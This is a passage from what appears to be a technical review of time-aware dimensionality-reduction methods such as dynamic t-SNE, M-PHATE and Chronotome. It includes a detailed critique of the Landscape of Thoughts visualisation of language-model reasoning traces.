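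PHATE replaces straight-line distances with distances based on a random walk through the data. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, describe the steps:

1. Convert the distances between points into similarities, using a curve that is wider where the points are sparser.
2. Divide each point's similarities by their sum. The result is a table P of the probabilities that a walker at one point hops to each of the others.
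3. Multiply P by itself to get Pᵗ, the probabilities of where the walker will be after t hops.
4. Define the distance between points i and j as ‖log Pᵗ(i) − log Pᵗ(j)‖, which compares the two walkers' chances of reaching every point in the data.
5. Find positions in the plane whose distances match these as closely as possible.

Because PHATE compares logarithms of probabilities, a destination that two points reach with probabilities 0.001 and 0.0001 adds as much to the distance between them as one they reach with probabilities 0.1 and 0.01. Unlikely, faraway destinations therefore influence the layout, which helps PHATE keep the large-scale shape that t-SNE tends to lose. The t hops are steps in a random walk between similar points, not reasoning steps. PHATE does not use the order of the data.

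EmbedOR also measures distance along a network of neighbours. It links each point to its 15 nearest neighbours and computes the curvature of each link, a number from −2 to 1. Links inside a tightly connected group have positive curvature, and links that bridge two otherwise separate groups have negative curvature. EmbedOR lengthens the bridges. At the setting Saidi and colleagues used, it treats a link with curvature −1 as about 21 times as long as a link of the same original length with curvature 1. It then finds the shortest paths through the network and uses their lengths in a neighbour embedding that combines parts of t-SNE and UMAP.

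Saidi and colleagues correlated the distance between two cells on the plot with the difference between their times. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Method | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Linear correlation (Pearson) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EmbedOR | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| t-SNE | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| UMAP | 0.609 | 0.620 |
| PHATE | 0.569 | 0.567 |

t-SNE does fairly well in these results. It scores within about 0.03 of the best method and beats PHATE, although PHATE was designed for trajectories. The comparison is a little uneven, because Saidi and colleagues searched many settings for t-SNE and UMAP and reported the best result, while EmbedOR ran on its defaults. Still, it shows that a projection with no information about time can recover a good deal of the temporal order when the underlying process changes gradually.

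A plot can correlate well with time and still contain breaks. UMAP broke the later part of development into separate pieces. t-SNE also stretched many links that EmbedOR treats as short, on average more than UMAP did, even though its correlation with time was higher. This comparison of stretched links favours EmbedOR, because EmbedOR's own distances define which links are short. The correlation with time is more independent, but it averages over all pairs of cells, so a few breaks between consecutive stages hardly affect it. The correlation also uses only the size of the time difference, so a plot that ran backwards would get the same score.

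### Penalising movement between frames

Rauber and colleagues wanted a series of frames, one for each time, in which a reader could follow the same items. Starting each t-SNE run from the previous layout helps align the frames, but they found that it can show change when the data hasn't changed. They applied this procedure to 100 identical copies of a dataset with 2,000 points. The layout changed noticeably between the first frame and the fiftieth because t-SNE was still improving it.

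A single run on all the times together also has a drawback. Rauber and colleagues object that if each frame shows only its own points, the places occupied by points from other times are left blank and can look like real gaps. One remedy is to show the other points in grey in the background, but this adds clutter.

Dynamic t-SNE instead fits all the frames together by minimising

C = Σₜ C[t] + (λ/2N) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖pᵢ[t] − pᵢ[t+1]‖²

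Here C[t] is the ordinary t-SNE loss for frame t, pᵢ[t] is the position of item i in that frame, and N is the number of items. The second term grows with the square of each item's movement between frames. During gradient descent, it pulls an item towards the midpoint between its positions in the previous and next frames. The parameter λ controls the strength of this pull, and at λ = 0 the frames are independent.

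Rauber and colleagues' synthetic test began with 200 points drawn from each of ten Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. In each of the next nine frames, every point moved 10% of the remaining distance towards the centre of its cloud. A correct projection should therefore show ten clusters that shrink in place. Without the movement penalty (λ = 0), the clusters changed places from frame to frame. With λ = 0.1, they kept their relative positions. The test favours the penalty because the correct projection contains no large movements for it to suppress.

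The paper also reports that clear separation between clusters in later frames improved their separation in earlier ones. This could mislead anyone studying reasoning. If correct and incorrect traces look alike until the last few steps, the layout may still start to separate the two groups before their states differ, because the penalty links each frame to the next. The plot would then suggest that the outcome was predictable early on.

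Dynamic t-SNE can also hide movement that all items share. It compares items only within a frame, and its penalty on movement between frames does not depend on how far an item moved in feature space. If every trace went from planning to calculation at the same step and the distances between traces stayed the same, the best layout would not move. The method is therefore suited to comparing traces at a given step, but poor at showing how far the reasoning has moved.

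Choosing λ is difficult for the same reasons. Rauber and colleagues warn that a large value biases the plot and a small one leaves misleading jumps, and they recommend comparing a low value with λ = 0. *Dynamic Word Embeddings* (2017), a study of how word meanings change, used a variant that starts with a penalty and reduces it exponentially towards zero during optimisation. The early penalty aligns the frames, and reducing it is meant to avoid a bias towards smooth paths. Some bias could remain, because t-SNE may stay in a local minimum near the smooth early layout.

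*A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) points out that Rauber and colleagues judged the stability of their plots by eye. Later work introduced numerical measures such as temporal stress, which compares how much each item changes in feature space with how far it moves on the plot. Such a measure would detect a plot that is smooth only because λ is large, but it requires the same items at each time step.

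### Adding arrows to the t-SNE loss

Poličar and Zupan treat each pair of consecutive states as an arrow on the plot. Normally, a researcher runs t-SNE and then draws the arrows on the finished layout. In their method the arrows also influence where the points go, through a loss with three parts:

L = L(t-SNE) + λ·L(direction) + μ·L(length)

The direction loss compares every pair of arrows. Each pair adds w(1 − u·v)² to the loss, where u and v are unit vectors along the two arrows and the weight w is larger the closer the arrows are on the plot. The squared term is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 for arrows at right angles and 4 for opposite arrows. The loss is therefore lowest when neighbouring arrows point the same way.

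The length loss pulls consecutive states together. It is the average of the arrows' lengths, each raised to a power α, for which Poličar and Zupan suggest 1 or 1.5. They considered preserving the original distances between consecutive states but decided against it because that would conflict with the t-SNE loss. They treat arrow length purely as a matter of readability, so a short arrow on one of these plots is not evidence of a small change.

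The tests of the method used five datasets with known order. Three were synthetic, with 1,000 points each: a ring, a ring made of six separate clusters, and a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions). The fourth contained photographs of 20 objects, each shown at 72 angles of rotation, and the fifth was a record of COVID-19 tests, cases and hospitalisations in Slovenia. The table gives the number of arrow crossings and a score for how well the plot preserves neighbourhoods (higher is better).

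| Dataset | Crossings, t-SNE | Crossings, both new losses | Neighbourhoods, t-SNE | Neighbourhoods, both new losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 27,504 | 27,183 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ring of six clusters | 158,541 | 45,064 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Swiss roll | 48,026 | 1,835 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rotating objects | 234 | 237 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| COVID-19 | 134 | 131 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The method greatly improved two synthetic plots and made almost no difference to the real data. On the ring of six clusters, though, plain UMAP had only 46,345 crossings without any information about order. Poličar and Zupan started t-SNE from a random layout, and a PCA start might have untangled some of the arrows without a new loss. On the Swiss roll, the rank correlation between distances in feature space and on the plot fell from 0.63 to 0.24. Unrolling a sheet has to change some distances, so this fall is not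 necessarily bad, but it makes lengths on the plot even less reliable.

Reasoning traces are particularly difficult for the direction loss because models backtrack. If a model moves from state A to state B and then returns, its two arrows overlap and point in opposite directions, and the direction loss penalises this arrangement most heavily. The layout can reduce the penalty by separating the outward and return paths or bending them into a loop. A real return to an earlier idea might then look like movement to somewhere new.

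The method is also slow on large datasets because the direction loss compares every arrow with every other. Poličar and Zupan put the limit at several thousand points, about as many as ten average AIME traces contain.

### Linking each unit to itself

Gigante and colleagues designed M-PHATE (Multislice PHATE) to show how the units of a neural network change during training. Each point on the plot is one unit at one epoch (a full pass through the training data). They describe each unit by its activations on a fixed sample of inputs, rescaled so that all units have the same mean and spread.

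M-PHATE changes the first step of PHATE, the similarities between points. It allows only two kinds of link:

- Different units in the same epoch have a link whose strength depends on how similar their activations are.
- A unit has a link to itself in every other epoch, again with a strength that depends on similarity.

All other similarities are zero. A random walk from unit 5 at epoch 10 to unit 7 at epoch 11 therefore takes at least two steps, one between units and one between epochs. PHATE then continues as usual.

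The 2019 test used a small network with three layers of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs to recognise handwritten digits. Gigante and colleagues measured what share of a point's ten nearest neighbours remained its neighbours on the plot, both among units in the same epoch and among the same unit's other epochs. They also tested whether units moved quickly on the plot when the network's validation loss (its error on held-out examples) was changing quickly.

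| | M-PHATE | Standard PHATE | Standard t-SNE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours kept, same epoch | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Neighbours kept, same unit over time | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Correlation with pace of learning | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

t-SNE kept nearby moments in a unit's history together as well as M-PHATE did, but speed on its plot had no relation to the pace of learning. This agrees with the mathematics, which gives no reason to expect t-SNE to preserve speed. The links account for much of M-PHATE's advantage, because PHATE without them reached a correlation of only 0.25.

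M-PHATE does not use the order of the epochs to link units. It computes the similarity between a unit at epoch 10 and the same unit at epoch 200 only from the two sets of activations, so shuffling the epochs would leave all the links unchanged. If the plot runs smoothly from early epochs to late ones, that is because the units changed gradually.

*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (MM-PHATE; Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update their hidden state after each item. Each point is one unit at one time-step of the sequence in one epoch. Links connect each point to the same unit at every other combination of time-step and epoch. This is somewhat closer to reasoning, because the data include progress through a sequence as well as through training.

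Xie and colleagues tested MM-PHATE on a simulated system whose behaviour is known from theory. A parameter μ determines whether the system settles to a point (μ below 0) or circles in a loop of radius √μ (μ above 0). In six simulated units, μ rose from −1 to 2, while in four control units it stayed at −1. MM-PHATE placed the epochs in order and drew the later ones as one coherent loop. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP mostly showed the loops getting larger. Some of this difference may come from how the data were prepared, since MM-PHATE rescales each unit's activations to a standard spread, while Xie and colleagues only centred the data for the other methods.

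They also trained a network of 20 recurrent units on brain recordings from monkeys making reaching movements. MM-PHATE preserved 82% of the ten nearest time-steps of the same unit, compared with 80% for UMAP and 68% for t-SNE. For the ten nearest units at the same time-step, MM-PHATE preserved 76%, UMAP 55% and t-SNE 67%. A random layout would preserve about 53% of these neighbouring units, because there are only 19 others to choose from, so UMAP did hardly better than chance.

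Xie and colleagues leave attention-based models, which include today's language models, to future work. An extension would also have to address what the points represent. M-PHATE and MM-PHATE plot units, so applying them to a language model would show how parts of the network regroup during a trace. Plotting one point for each state of the reasoning requires a different construction. Plain PHATE can do this, and researchers have used it for latent reasoning, but it lacks the links across time that accounted for the better results in these tests.

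### Time as a third axis

*Chronotome* (Lim, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) places similar items near each other in two dimensions and uses a third for time, which avoids the problem of fitting time into a plane. Users can rotate the plot to look along the time axis, which gives an ordinary map, or from the side, which shows when each topic appears.

A spring simulation sets the positions in the plane. For two items whose embeddings have cosine similarity s, the spring has a natural length of 1 − s and a stiffness of s, so very similar items pull strongly towards a short distance. Pairs below a similarity threshold repel each other. New items arrive in batches, and each batch multiplies the mass of the older items by 1.618. After five batches an item is about 11 times as heavy as at first and moves correspondingly less under the same force. This keeps the map from rearranging with each batch,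 but it also gives early items more influence on the layout than late ones.

Lim and colleagues demonstrated Chronotome on 669 tweets by Bill Gates, 761 paintings by Picasso and 1,000 frames from the film *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The film is the closest to a reasoning trace because it is one sequence of new states. The demonstrations illustrate what the tool can do through short stories about users exploring the data. They don't measure accuracy or compare Chronotome with another method, so they don't show whether its maps are reliable.

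The time axis helps with reasoning traces because it always keeps the batches in the correct order and the layout does not favour short movements between consecutive items. A sudden change of subject can therefore appear as a sudden change of position. Order within a batch is lost because all its items share the same height. The practical limit is about 1,000 points, or two average AIME traces, and the display already slows to one frame per second at 900 points. Poličar and Zupan add that three-dimensional plots are prone to clutter and depend heavily on the viewing angle.

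### Smooth plots of data that jump

Ordinary t-SNE can turn a smooth path into jumps, and a penalty on movement can cause the opposite error. Suppose an item stays in one place for several frames, jumps 10 units across the plot and then stays there. Dynamic t-SNE squares each movement, so the jump adds 100 to the sum of squares. Drawing the same change as five movements of 2 units adds 5 × 4 = 20. Unless the gradual path raises the ordinary t-SNE loss enough to outweigh this difference, the method will draw the sudden change as a gradual one.

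Poličar and Zupan's length loss has the same effect when α is above 1. At α = 1.5, one arrow of length 10 adds 31.6 to the loss, while five arrows of length 2 add 14.1. At α = 1 both add 10, so the loss penalises a longer path but not an uneven one. MM-PHATE has no explicit penalty on movement, but Xie and colleagues caution that it relies on continuity and that abrupt changes in training may make its plots harder to interpret.

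A researcher might hope to find sudden insights or switches to a new approach in a reasoning trace, but a smooth path from one of these methods is weak evidence that none occurred.

A shuffled-order control can show how much of the apparent order comes from the method. The researcher shuffles the vectors within each trace and runs the same method with the same settings. After perhaps 99 shuffles, the researcher compares the real plot with the shuffled ones on a measure such as the number of crossings. If many shuffled plots look just as orderly, the method has imposed the order. If the real plot is more orderly than all 99, chance alone would produce that result about once in 100 times.

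Poličar and Zupan ran a version of this control by assigning the ends of the arrows at random in all five datasets. Ordinary t-SNE recovered the shape of the simple ring, since it ignores the arrows. The ring disappeared with a direction-loss strength of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ that they recommend for most datasets. The length loss did less harm and largely preserved the shapes at its recommended strengths.

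The usual quality scores stayed fairly stable until the strength of the direction loss reached 10⁻⁵, although the ring had already disappeared at half that strength. Poličar and Zupan advise using the method only where there is reason to expect a meaningful order, and comparing every plot with ordinary t-SNE. Their control mainly shows that a false order can destroy real structure. Testing whether a smooth path is real would also require comparing how orderly the arrows look under the true order and under the shuffled orders.

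The papers on dynamic t-SNE, M-PHATE, MM-PHATE and Chronotome describe other kinds of test. Rauber and colleagues used 100 identical datasets, a useful check for false change, but they applied it to ordinary t-SNE with reused layouts. For M-PHATE, shuffling whole epochs would be pointless because the links do not depend on epoch numbers. A better control would shuffle unit identities separately in each epoch, so that the links across time join unrelated units.

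With reasoning traces, the researcher should compute the hidden states first and then shuffle the vectors. Shuffling the text and running the model again would change the vectors themselves, so the comparison would mix the effect of the plotting method with the effect of scrambled text on the model.

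## Density landscapes cut into time slices: the Landscape of Thoughts study

Time-aware projections build time into the layout, but researchers can also use ordinary t-SNE and add time afterwards. In Landscape of Thoughts, Zhou and colleagues run t-SNE on the states of many traces, sort the points by how far along their traces they lie, and draw a separate density map for each stage. They released the study in March 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

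### From answer probabilities to points

The method needs a multiple-choice question with k options, c₁ to cₖ. The distance from sᵢ, the state after step i, to option cⱼ is the option's text perplexity. For a one-token option, this is one over its probability. Text perplexity averages over tokens, so longer options do not look less likely merely because of their length. For example, a two-token option whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.08 has a total probability of 0.04 but a distance of 5, the same as a one-token option with probability 0.2.

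Zhou and colleagues then divide each of the k distances by their sum to get the features. Suppose a question has four one-token options with the probabilities below, and other text has the remaining 0.2.

| Option | Probability | Distance | Feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.1 | 10 | 0.36 |

A small feature means a strong preference. Dividing by the sum removes the overall level, so probabilities of 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 would give the same four features. So a state in which the model is about to name an answer can land on the same point as one in which it is about to write something else.

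The features are most sensitive to options with very low probabilities. If the probability of D falls from 0.1 to 0.01, its distance rises to 100 and the features become 0.02, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.85. Although the other three probabilities stay the same, the vector moves about four and a half times as far as it would if the model's first and second choices swapped probabilities.

To show where the answers are, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point, or landmark, for each of the k options. The landmark for option j has 0 in position j and 1/k everywhere else, so with four options the landmark for A is (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). When the model is almost certain of A and finds the others equally unlikely, its state approaches (0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33). That state is close to the landmark but can never coincide with it, because a state's features sum to 1 and this landmark's sum to 0.75.

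The mismatch is worse for yes/no questions. The landmark for "yes" is (0, 0.5), which is 0.5 away from both complete certainty of "yes" at (0, 1) and complete indecision at (0.5, 0.5). The two features of a yes/no question sum to 1, so a single number describes each state, and any two-dimensional shape in the landscape comes from t-SNE.

### One layout, five slices

All the vectors go into one matrix, with r traces of n states each (n can vary in practice) and the k landmarks at the end:

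S = [s₁⁽¹⁾, …, sₙ⁽¹⁾, …, s₁⁽ʳ⁾, …, sₙ⁽ʳ⁾, c₁, …, cₖ]

For each dataset, Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 questions and 10 traces per question. Their largest model averaged about 13.6 steps per trace in one set of results, which would make roughly 6,800 states. To pool the questions, they reordered the options so that the correct one always came first. They then ran t-SNE once for each combination of dataset and model.

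After the reordering, the first landmark represents the right answer for every question. The other landmarks have no fixed meaning across questions, because the third option of one question is unrelated to the third option of the next. A cluster around one of them contains states where the model favours some wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues accept this and say that two states are comparable when the model spreads its preference over the options in a similar way, even if the answers themselves are unrelated.

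Landscape of Thoughts introduces time only at this point, by dividing each trace into five consecutive stages, each with 20% of its states. It also separates the traces that end correctly from those that end incorrectly, which gives two rows of five maps. All five stages come from one t-SNE run, so they share the same coordinates and a reader can see where the states concentrate as reasoning proceeds.

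The maps do not show which point in one slice became which point in the next. Suppose two consecutive slices each show 50 traces near answer A and 50 near answer B. The maps would look the same whether no trace changed its answer between the slices or all 100 did.

Order within a slice disappears too. A slice covers about three steps of a 14-step trace, but would cover 94 steps of an average AIME trace. Longer traces also contribute more points, so a 40-step trace has four times the weight of a 10-step trace in every map.

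The online version on Zhou and colleagues' project page restores some of the detail. It has a progress bar for choosing a stage, and readers can hover over a point to see the text behind it. This helps with checking individual states, but checking thousands of them would bring back the labour that the map was meant to save.

### How smoothing creates terrain

The coloured regions come from kernel density estimation, also known as the Parzen window method. It puts a small Gaussian hill on every point and adds up the hills. The height at a place v on the plot is

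p(v) = (1/rn) Σ exp(−‖v − s‖² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the positions s of the states, and σ sets the width of each hill. Zhou and colleagues shade higher places darker.

The choice of σ can decide how many hills appear. Take two states that are 2 units apart, and leave out the constant in front of the sum:

| Width σ | Height at each state | Height halfway between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
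| 1 | 1.14 | 1.21 |

The map has two hills and a valley at the smaller width but only one hill at the larger width, where the darkest spot contains no states. A reader might mistake that spot for a common intermediate stage of reasoning.

t-SNE also changes the density before any smoothing takes place. Because every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, crowded regions tend to spread out on the plot and sparse ones to shrink, so a dark region does not necessarily hold the most similar states. It is safer to compare the same region across slices. If the smoothing and colour scale stay the same, a region that darkens from one slice to the next has gained a larger share of the states.

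### Wrong traces settle early, correct traces late

Zhou and colleagues studied four Llama models from 2024, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The questions came from AQuA (algebra word problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several facts). They compared four ways of reasoning. In chain of thought, the model writes a single sequence of steps. In least-to-most, it splits the problem into simpler ones. In tree of thought and Monte Carlo tree search, it explores several branches.

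The states start out scattered. Traces that end incorrectly usually cluster around wrong answers in the 20–40% slice, whereas correct traces cluster around the right answer only in the 80–100% slice. The states of larger models cluster more densely around the right answer at the end, which is consistent with their higher accuracy on AQuA (15.8% for the smallest model and 84.4% for the largest).

Some of this pattern follows from the design. The features measure preference for each answer, and the maps are sorted by each trace's final answer, so the correct and incorrect groups should end up in different places, and the informative part is the timing.

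The timing is hard to reconcile with another of the study's results. Zhou and colleagues call a state consistent if it has the same preferred option as the last state in the trace, and they found that incorrect traces were less consistent than correct ones. But if an incorrect trace had settled on its answer by the 20–40% slice, most of its states should be consistent. An appendix describes failed traces as "highly consistent around a wrong option", which contradicts the measurement.

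Both results could be true if the overall distribution of traces settles while individual traces keep moving. Incorrect traces might stay among the wrong answers from early on but switch from one wrong answer to another. The density maps cannot distinguish this from traces that settle early on a single answer, but counting how often each trace switches answers would.

High consistency is also not clear evidence of good reasoning. As a control, Zhou and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model generate random thoughts and joined 2 to 32 of them into chains. These chains scored between 0.66 and 0.92 for consistency, while the same model's real traces averaged 0.48. A trace may be consistent because its text has little effect on the model's preference.

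The claim that larger models are more consistent is only partly supported. From smallest to largest, the models scored 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.55 on MMLU, and 0.17, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.52 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. The largest model scored well above the others on both, but scores among the other three did not rise steadily with size. In another set of averages, the smallest and largest models both scored 0.51.

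In a check of the 8-billion-parameter model on AQuA, only 9 of 500 traces came near the right answer and then ended at a wrong one. In one, about an appliance sold at a discount, the right answer was 28%, option B. The model calculated 28% at step 11, repeated it at step 12 and then gave C as its answer. The distance to the correct answer rose from 0.077 to 0.182. The whole trace belongs to the incorrect group on the landscape, although the only mistake in the published steps is the letter.

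### The uncertainty score

Zhou and colleagues measure uncertainty as the entropy of the features f₁ to fₖ:

Uncertainty(sᵢ) = −Σⱼ fⱼ log fⱼ

The score measures how evenly the model rejects options, because the features are distances, which are largest for the options the model rejects. Landscape of Thoughts interprets a low score as a strong preference for one option, which would be right if the features were probabilities. The table below compares the score with the entropy of the answer probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. It assumes that there are four options and that all the rejected ones are equally unlikely.

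| Model's preference | Features | Entropy of features | Entropy of probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain of one option | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0 |
| Tie between two | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Tie between three | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| No preference | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |

The uncertainty score is higher when a model gives one option nearly all the probability than when it splits the probability evenly between two. The score is lowest when the model rules out one of four options and rates the other three equally likely.

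In the study, average uncertainty mostly rises during a trace and dips slightly in the last 20%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise to exploration and the dip to the model committing to an answer. But the score would also rise, from 0.69 to 1.10, if a model moved from a tie between two options to near-certainty, so the curve is compatible with either growing doubt or growing confidence.

This is easy to fix by taking one over each distance and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The worked example then gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy of those numbers is an ordinary measure of uncertainty. For yes/no questions, the fix only swaps the two numbers and leaves the entropy unchanged, so the StrategyQA scores already measure uncertainty.

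### Two measures of convergence that disagree

Zhou and colleagues calculated a convergence coefficient to test the visual impressions. They take a distance dᵢ at each step, fit the line log dᵢ ≈ α + βi, and report e^β, the factor by which the distance changes per step. A value below 1 means the trace is getting closer.

They also calculated what they call speed, which is the straight-line distance between the first and last states divided by the length of the whole path. The results for the largest model on AQuA were:

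| Method | Accuracy | Coefficient, correct traces | Coefficient, incorrect traces | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 84.4% | 1.026 | 0.975 | 0.322 |
| Least-to-most | 82.2% | 1.026 | 0.989 | 0.224 |
| Tree of thought | 81.6% | 1.004 | 0.987 | 0.205 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 75.8% | 1.002 | 0.985 | 0.198 |

Incorrect traces have the lower coefficient in all four rows, and the reported p-value for the difference is 0.008. With chain of thought, the distance between incorrect traces and their destination shrinks by 2.5% per step, or 28% over 13 steps. For correct traces it grows by 2.6% per step, or 40% over 13 steps. By this measure, correct traces on average move away from their destination rather than approaching it slowly, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix.

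The meaning of these numbers depends on which distance was used, and different passages in the appendices define it as the distance to the trace's own last state, to the correct answer, or to "the final answer". For an incorrect trace, 0.975 means that the trace is closing in on its own wrong answer under the first definition, but on the correct answer under the second. The claim that wrong traces settle early requires the first definition.

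t-SNE distorts distances, but Zhou and colleagues say that they define and test every core claim in the original feature space, and that none of the results relies on the geometry of the plot. This addresses the problem for consistency, uncertainty and the convergence coefficient, which they calculate from the features, but not for speed, which they calculate from positions on the plot.

Speed is the same ratio as straightness in Tristram and colleagues' study of videos. There, the t-SNE plot greatly exaggerated the difference between two kinds of features. Speed also depends on the number of steps. A random walk of n equal steps has a speed of about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 steps and 0.20 for 25. A method that takes more steps could therefore have a lower speed even if its paths wander no more than those of other methods.

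Zhou and colleagues report a very strong relation between speed and accuracy, with a p-value of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. The four pairs in the table have a correlation of 0.72, which gives a p-value of only about 0.28 with so few points, so the published value must come from a finer breakdown of the data.

The two measures also give opposite results, which is the more serious problem. One of the study's main observations is that, among correct traces, methods that converge faster are more accurate. Speed, calculated on the t-SNE plot, fits this observation. But in the feature space, where Zhou and colleagues say their claims are grounded, the two most accurate methods have the highest convergence coefficients for correct traces, which means that they converge the least. Since each state has only a handful of features, they could easily recalculate speed in the feature space.

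Landscape of Thoughts also compares the density maps of its datasets, using a score that is 1 for identical distributions. It concludes that AQuA, MMLU and StrategyQA resemble one another and that CommonsenseQA is different. The scores are less clear-cut, because StrategyQA is closer to CommonsenseQA (0.889) than to MMLU (0.870).

### Reruns and open-ended questions

Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with UMAP and with PaCMAP, a similar method that also uses pairs of points at middle and long distances. The clusters changed shape, but incorrect traces still gathered early and correct ones late, so t-SNE alone is unlikely to have produced the pattern. The comparison does not test the features, because all three methods start from the same vectors.

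Other reruns changed the data. The main pattern survived when they:

- split the steps at commas as well as full stops, or merged neighbouring steps
- changed the order of the answer options
- used Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters
- sampled anywhere from 10 to 50 traces per question
- kept only the questions that the model usually got wrong, although the incorrect traces then gathered less tightly at the end

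Zhou and colleagues also tried models trained for long reasoning, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models' paths were more complicated, with self-checks and backtracking. In their conference slides, they label points on such a landscape with remarks like "wait" and "let me check".

Landscape of Thoughts judges most of these reruns by eye. A control that shuffles the states within each trace before slicing would show how much drift can appear by chance.

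The method can handle open-ended questions if someone supplies answer options. For two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, a Llama model wrote three plausible wrong answers per question and people removed the trivial ones. For StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that tests a model's safeguards, the options were "true" and "false". Incorrect traces approached the wrong answers in the 60–80% slice, and correct traces reached the right one in the 80–100% slice. Zhou and colleagues see the same pattern as before, but the gap between incorrect and correct traces is one slice here, compared with about three earlier.

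They also warn that a model may invent wrong answers that are too easy to dismiss. The features worsen this problem because a very unlikely option can dominate the vector, as option D did in the worked example. The landscape would then mostly show how implausible the invented answer was.

Compute also limits the method, which needs one pass through the model for every combination of step and option. A 14-step trace with five options takes about 70 passes, and an average AIME trace takes more than 2,300.

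### The verifier and its baseline

If the features contain information about reasoning, they should help identify correct answers. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from a trace's features and consistency whether its answer was correct. They used only 20 training questions per dataset. At test time, each trace votes for its own answer, and the forest sets the weight of the vote.

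With 10 traces per question, the gains were small. On AQuA with chain of thought, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 60% to 63% for the 8-billion one and from 72% to 73% for the largest. The difference was striking on StrategyQA with 50 traces, where the verifier's accuracy was above 65% while that of a simple majority vote stayed at about 30%.

StrategyQA has yes/no questions, so random guessing would average 50%. On 50 questions, it would score 30% or less only about 3 times in 1,000. The majority vote must therefore be wrong for a systematic reason. The two obvious explanations are that the model may lean towards the wrong answer on most of these questions, or that many traces may contain no readable "yes" or "no" and count as wrong.

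In the first case, reversing every majority vote would score about 70%, better than the verifier. The forest could come close to that score by learning that the majority is usually wrong and giving more weight to traces with a different answer. This would explain why it needs so many traces, since a single trace has no majority to be compared with. In the second case, the forest might only be learning to ignore traces without a usable answer, which, like favouring minority answers, is not the same as recognising good reasoning.

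The detailed results for the 3-billion-parameter model fit either explanation:

| Traces per question | Consistency only | Features only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 10 | 32% | 32% | 34% |
| 20 | 32% | 30% | 46% |
| 30 | 32% | 36% | 56% |
| 40 | 32% | 34% | 68% |
| 50 | 32% | 30% | 66% |

The smaller gains on AQuA are better evidence that the features carry some information, because the baseline there is well above the 20% expected from guessing. A fair test of the larger effect would need a yes/no dataset on which the majority vote is right more than half the time.

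Anyone who reuses the verifier also has to change the order of the options. The landscape puts the correct answer first, so keeping this order would include the solution in the verifier's input, and at test time nobody knows which answer is correct.

### Surfaces whose height is a measurement

The height of a density landscape depends on how many states lie nearby. It does not directly measure anything about the states themselves, such as how confident the model is. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, draw a different kind of landscape, in which every point is a prompt and the height is

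Φ(x) = (log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x))²

Here y₁ and y₂ are the model's most likely and second most likely outputs for prompt x. The height is 0.48 if their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, and 8.4 if they are 0.9 and 0.05. It is zero when the two outputs are equally likely, so the zero contour is the decision boundary, where the model is about to switch from one output to another. Liang and colleagues prove this equivalence and estimate the heights by sampling outputs, 2,500 per prompt for most of their maps.

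Liang and colleagues place the prompts with UMAP and interpolate between them to draw the surface. They compare three versions: one copies the height of the nearest prompt, one draws straight slopes between prompts, and one fits a smooth cubic surface. The cubic version dips below zero in places where there are no prompts. The heights are squared numbers, which cannot be negative, and Liang and colleagues identify the dips as an artefact of the interpolation.

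Interpolation can also create false terrain that is harder to notice. Suppose the model prefers output A for one prompt, with a log gap of 2, and prefers output B by the same margin for a neighbouring prompt. Both heights are 4, so linear interpolation between them stays at 4. But if the preference changes gradually from one prompt to the other, it must pass through a tie. The height there is zero, so the interpolated surface would hide the boundary it is meant to show.

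A density map has a similar weakness, but it is harder to notice. The map's height between two groups of states is always positive, so no value is obviously impossible. In both kinds of landscape, the heights between data points depend on the smoothing or interpolation, and a reader can check them only if the points are visible. Liang and colleagues base their numerical conclusions on the heights at actual prompts, before any projection.

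The same kind of height would work for reasoning traces. Zhou and colleagues' answer probabilities are enough to calculate the gap between the two leading options after every step. Colouring each state by that gap, with no smoothing, would distinguish a model that is nearly certain from one that is undecided between two answers. Showing where a trace went next would still require lines or arrows.

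## Trajectory plots of hidden states and text embeddings

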